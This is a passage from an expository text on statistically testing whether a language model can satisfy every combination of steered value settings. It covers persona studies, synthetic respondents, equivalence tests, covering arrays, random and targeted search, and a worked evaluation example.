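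Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, came closer to measuring interactions. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 seven pairs of opposite personas, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive, and calculated the nine AMCEs for each persona. A change in an AMCE between two personas is an interaction between the persona and that factor. Some personas reversed a model's preference, whereas no group of people reversed any of the nine. GPT-4o normally favoured people of higher social status, for example, but favoured those of lower status when given a progressive persona.

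Political personas changed GPT-4o's choices far more than political views changed people's. This may be partly because real progressives hold many different views, while a model told only that it is "a progressive person" has little to go on except a stereotype. Each persona had one trait, so the study doesn't show how a model would combine two. The three models it tested are also now old.

### Synthetic respondents

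Some researchers hope to replace survey respondents with language models that simulate them. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this on six published conjoint studies. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each respondent's demographic details and the same profiles that respondents saw in the original studies.

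The results grew worse as the tests became more demanding:

| What the models had to reproduce | Result |
|---|---|
| How often people chose each attribute level | Passed in every study with every model |
| Whether each attribute helped or hurt | Usually passed or came close |
| The size of each effect | Usually failed |
| Effects within subgroups | Less accurate and less stable than overall effects |
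| Which complete profiles people chose | Mixed, with all models failing in three studies |
| Each person's choices | Failed wherever they could test it |

The success in the first row means little, because even random answers would easily pass. Suppose an attribute has two levels, and respondents choose them 52.5% and 47.5% of the time. A model that answered at random would choose each 50% of the time. On the measure that Hung and colleagues used, the distance between the respondents' choices and the model's is only about 0.02, and anything below 0.3 counts as a match. Most effects in conjoint experiments are about this size.

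Human inconsistency can't fully explain the failure in the last row. If people answer against their own preferences about 15% of the time, as the results of Clayton and colleagues suggest, even a perfect model of those preferences would match only about 85% of their answers. That is still well above the pass mark of 0.7 out of 1.

Changing the model often altered the estimates by more than the sampling error, which a researcher using only one model would have missed. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, usually mattered much less. The published studies may have been in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier. Hung and colleagues deliberately avoided the most advanced and expensive models, so newer ones may do better.

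These weaknesses limit what synthetic users can contribute to a steering experiment. A developer might ask them which values clients will request, to weight the combinations realistically. The answers could roughly indicate how popular each value is. But the weighting depends on which values people want together, and the models reproduced combinations much less reliably than single attributes.

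## Deciding whether a model holds every combination

An experiment can avoid all the errors described so far, find only small interactions, and still miss a combination that fails. Small interactions support the average claim, but the universal claim is about individual cells, so testing it requires a rule for deciding whether a cell passes and a way to search for cells that fail.

### Why small interactions are not enough

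A failure in one cell changes every coefficient by the same amount. With ten two-level settings, a candour score 60 points too low in one cell changes each by only 60/1,024, or about 0.06 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, detecting a coefficient that small with 80% power takes about half a million responses, whereas a handful of responses from the failing cell would reveal the problem.

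Small interactions can also add up. If each of the 45 two-way interactions has a coefficient of −1 on the candour score, none looks serious on its own, but together they lower the score by 45 points when all ten settings are high.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) found a similar gap between averages and individual failures in models that answer questions about images. They combined five kinds of image damage, such as blur, with five kinds of text error, such as typing mistakes. Each had four strengths, which made 400 combinations per question. They tested these combinations on questions that a model had answered correctly both in their original form and with each kind of damage or error applied alone. Qwen2.5-VL failed only 0.5% of the combined tests, but 29% of the questions had at least one failure. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 0.4% and 26%. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan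 and Wang reran them, so chance explains little of this. The models were small and open, and the study did not test values, but the same arithmetic would apply to value settings.

### What counts as a pass

Software testers have to know the correct result of a test before they can say whether a program passed it. They call this the oracle problem. In a steering experiment, the solution is a pass criterion fixed in advance. A response passes if it meets three conditions:

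- Every requested value scores within a preset tolerance of its target.
- The text is acceptably fluent.
- No other value has moved by more than a preset amount from its score in the unsteered model's answer to the same prompt.

Radevski and colleagues used the first condition in their test of composition tokens and separately scored the quality of the responses that met it. They did not check for side effects, which matter more for values than for word counts.

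Judging each response is safer than judging the average score in a cell, which can hit the target even if no single response does. The experimenter can require that, say, at least 80% of responses in a cell pass, but should allow for chance by calculating a confidence interval. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, the interval from the most common formula shrinks to zero width when a model gets everything right. The Clopper–Pearson interval does not, and runs from 93% to 100% if 50 out of 50 responses pass.

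This criterion does not suit conflict prompts, which need a priority rule instead.

### Showing that an interaction is small

An interaction may be non-significant because it is small or because the experiment was too imprecise to detect it. Researchers often ignore the second possibility. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

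An equivalence test can show that an interaction lies inside a preset margin, although no experiment can show that it is exactly zero. The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an interaction above the margin and one to rule out an interaction below it. If both are significant at the 5% level, the interaction counts as negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

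Suppose the margin is 4 points either way on the difference of differences. The standard errors below come from the earlier example with 400 prompts, where using a single wording raised the standard error from 0.84 to 3.1.

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant? | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | −0.4 to 2.4 | No | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
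| 6.0 | 0.84 | 4.6 to 7.4 | Yes | No |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | −4.1 to 6.1 | No | No |

The first and last rows have the same nonsignificant estimate, but only the first is evidence that the interaction is small. The interaction in the second row is real but too small to matter.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest basing the margin on the smallest effect that would change a decision. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no such figure use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. A developer should be able to do better by asking clients how large a drop in candour they would notice.

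If the true interaction is zero, an experiment has an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the margin is about 2.9 standard errors, or 2.5 points in the first row. Showing that all 450 interactions among ten settings are negligible requires a wider margin, because every test has to succeed. If the estimates are independent, the margin must be about 5.1 standard errors, or 4.3 points, for an 80% chance of success. Even if every test succeeds, the estimates are averages over cells, so a single cell could still fail.

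### Testing random cells

Suppose an experimenter draws 300 of the 1,024 cells at random, all of them pass, and every verdict is correct. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of three", which drug safety researchers use for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. The rule sets the upper 95% limit on the rate at 3/*n*. For 300 cells, the limit is 1%, or about ten failing cells among the 1,024.

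The rule slightly overstates the risk when the sample is a large part of the whole. If *h* of *N* cells fail and the experimenter tests *B* different cells, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − C(*N* − *h*, *B*) / C(*N*, *B*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Eight failing cells would escape a sample of 300 about 6% of the time and nine about 4% of the time, so the limit is really eight. A single failing cell would escape 71% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the experimenter would have to test 973 cells.

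Wrong verdicts weaken the upper limit on the share of cells that fail. If the test mistakenly passes a fifth of failing cells, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. With 20 settings, which make just over a million cells, even a 1% limit allows more than 10,000 failures.

An operator may care more about the share of requests that fail than the share of cells that fail. Testing combinations drawn from the expected mix of requests gives a bound on the share of failing requests.

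### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of levels for every pair of factors, or every three, at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of levels for any three of ten two-level factors. If the ten factors have four levels each, 151 tests are enough, whereas random testing would need more than 900 to do the same. Unlike a fractional factorial design, a covering array need not be balanced, so it is good for finding failures but not for estimating effects.

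The case for covering arrays is that software failures usually depend on only a few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. None of the failures they compared from medical devices, a web browser and a web server needed more than six conditions, and NIST says it still hasn't seen a failure that did. If that held for value settings, testing every combination of six settings would catch every failure that testing all the settings together would.

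Failures in a language model may depend on more settings at once than failures in ordinary software do. A typical software fault is in code that runs only under certain conditions, such as low pressure and high volume, and the other inputs don't matter. A language model has no separate code for high candour with high kindness. Every instruction in the prompt can affect every word of the answer, and Harada and colleagues found that instructions became harder to follow as their number grew. A failure could therefore depend on all ten settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that nobody can know in advance how many conditions a failure will need, and called for studies of other kinds of software.

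Tests on AI models are not very encouraging. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, tested chatbots and in-car assistants with requests that combined features such as politeness, slang, topic and spelling errors. Tests built to cover four-way combinations found about as many failures as random ones. Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions, those that failed at least one combination, that each method found:

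| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

A covering array is a cheap minimum, then, but passing one is weak evidence for the universal claim.

### Targeted search

Judging by the bottom rows of the table, it helps to start where failures are likely. For values, the obvious places to start are opposed values on Schwartz's circle, combinations that few people hold, and cells where earlier models failed.

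Testing only the strongest settings can also miss failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of the strongest damage, 14% failed at least one other combination in Qwen2.5-VL and 11% did in Qwen3-VL. Likewise, a model that passes with every value at its highest or lowest setting may fail at settings in between.

A computer can also guide the search. Sorokin and colleagues started with random combinations, kept those that produced the worst answers, and repeatedly mixed and altered them. This found 2.5 times as many failures on average as the other methods, but not always more kinds of failure. With Mistral 7B in the safety test, random testing reached 92% of the clusters of failures, while the guided search reached 82%.

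If a targeted search finds nothing, the experimenter can't apply the rule of three, because the cells were not a random sample. It makes sense to split the budget between targeted search and random sampling.

### Predicting untested cells

The results from the tested cells can also guide the search. Shyamal and colleagues use the −1/+1 regression described earlier, but assume that every interaction above some order is zero. With ten settings and no interactions above two-way, the regression has 56 coefficients. After estimating them, the experimenter can predict a score for all 1,024 cells, including the untested ones.

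The experimenter can then test the cells predicted to do worst, along with some random cells kept out of the fitting. The random cells show how far to trust the fitted model. If their scores are much further from the predictions than noise would explain, the fitted model is probably missing higher-order interactions.

This method is good at finding failures that build up from several pairs of settings, like the 45-point drop above, but it can barely detect a failure in a single cell. A statistical model with 56 of the 1,024 coefficients can reproduce only 56/1,024, or 5.5%, of such a failure. Even with perfect data from every cell, a 60-point drop would appear as 3.3 points.

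### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can hold every combination of low and high settings for six values: candour, kindness, tradition, caution, autonomy (respect for the user's own choices) and thrift. There are 64 such combinations, or cells. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The developer first sets the criteria for a passing response. Its score on each value must be within 20 points of the target, which is 25 for a low setting and 75 for a high one. Its fluency must be at least 4 out of 5, and its scores on four other values must be within 20 points of the unsteered answer's. The developer writes 200 prompts on which a good response could satisfy all six settings, and leaves conflict prompts for a separate test. The developer then collects one response to each prompt in every cell, randomising the wording and order of the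 instructions. A cell passes if the 95% Wilson interval for its share of passing responses is entirely above 80%, which requires at least 172 passes out of 200. The Wilson interval is another method that works well at high pass rates.

Judging each cell separately takes 200 responses per cell, so the developer begins with half the cells, those with an even number of high settings. This half-fraction has resolution VI and includes every combination of any five settings exactly once.

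Before collecting data, the developer names three interactions of interest and a margin of 4 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the results are:

| Interaction | Score | Estimate | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour × kindness | Candour | −10.0 | −11.6 to −8.4 | Too large |
| Tradition × autonomy | Autonomy | 0.8 | −0.8 to 2.4 | Negligible |
| Caution × autonomy | Autonomy | −2.9 | −4.5 to −1.3 | Real, but size unresolved |

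Thirty of the 32 cells pass. Both failing cells have candour, kindness, tradition and caution set high, and their candour scores average 35 instead of 75. Autonomy and thrift are also high in one of these cells, and both are low in the other.

Autonomy and thrift also appear to have an interaction of −10 on candour, which nobody predicted. In this design, that interaction is aliased with the four-way interaction of the other settings, so the failing cells could have produced the apparent effect.

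Testing follow-up cells can resolve the question. A statistical model fitted with main effects and two-way interactions predicts that candour will fall 25 points short in two untested cells, which have the same four settings (candour, kindness, tradition and caution) high and just one of autonomy and thrift high. Both cells fail, again with candour scores of about 35, so the failure does not depend on autonomy or thrift. The next-worst predictions are for eight cells with three of the four settings high, and all eight pass. The candour–kindness interaction is therefore −40 when tradition and caution are both high and zero otherwise, which averages to the estimated −10.

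The developer then draws six of the remaining 22 cells at random, and they pass too. By itself this proves little, since if seven of the 22 would fail, a sample of six would still miss all seven 7% of the time. The half-fraction gives better assurance. If the verdicts are right, those first 32 cells would have revealed any failure triggered by a combination of five or fewer settings, so any other failure must depend on all six.

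Finally, the developer reruns the four failing cells on 200 new prompts, and they fail again. The whole evaluation has taken 10,400 responses. The developer publishes this statement, along with the versions of the model, the instructions and the judge:

We tested 48 of the 64 combinations of six values, each set low or high, on prompts where one response could serve all six. The model passed on 44 and failed on the four combinations with candour, kindness, tradition and caution all high, where it was not candid enough. We have not tested the other 16 combinations, intermediate settings, or prompts on which the values conflict.

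Running the last 16 cells would take another 3,200 responses. That is worth doing with so few cells left, and a developer can't support a claim about all 64 combinations without it.

### What to do about a failure

How a developer should respond to a failing combination depends on how many clients want it and how much harm a bad answer could do. If clients often ask for it, the developer can reword the instructions or retrain the model. Either change may affect cells that used to pass, so the developer has to test those again on prompts not used in training. The old failures are a good place to start. In Wan and Wang's study, testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 70% of the vulnerable questions within ten tests, compared with about 30% when testing the strongest damage first.

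A warning may be enough when few clients want the combination. Clients choose their settings before the model writes anything, so the product can show the warning first. If a bad answer could cause serious harm, the product should block the combination instead. This works well in the example, where one rule covers all four failures.

Failures with no clear pattern are harder to deal with, because listing the known exceptions would imply that every other combination works, when the untested ones probably include more failures. The developer then has to make a narrower claim, either naming the combinations that passed or using a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share that fail.
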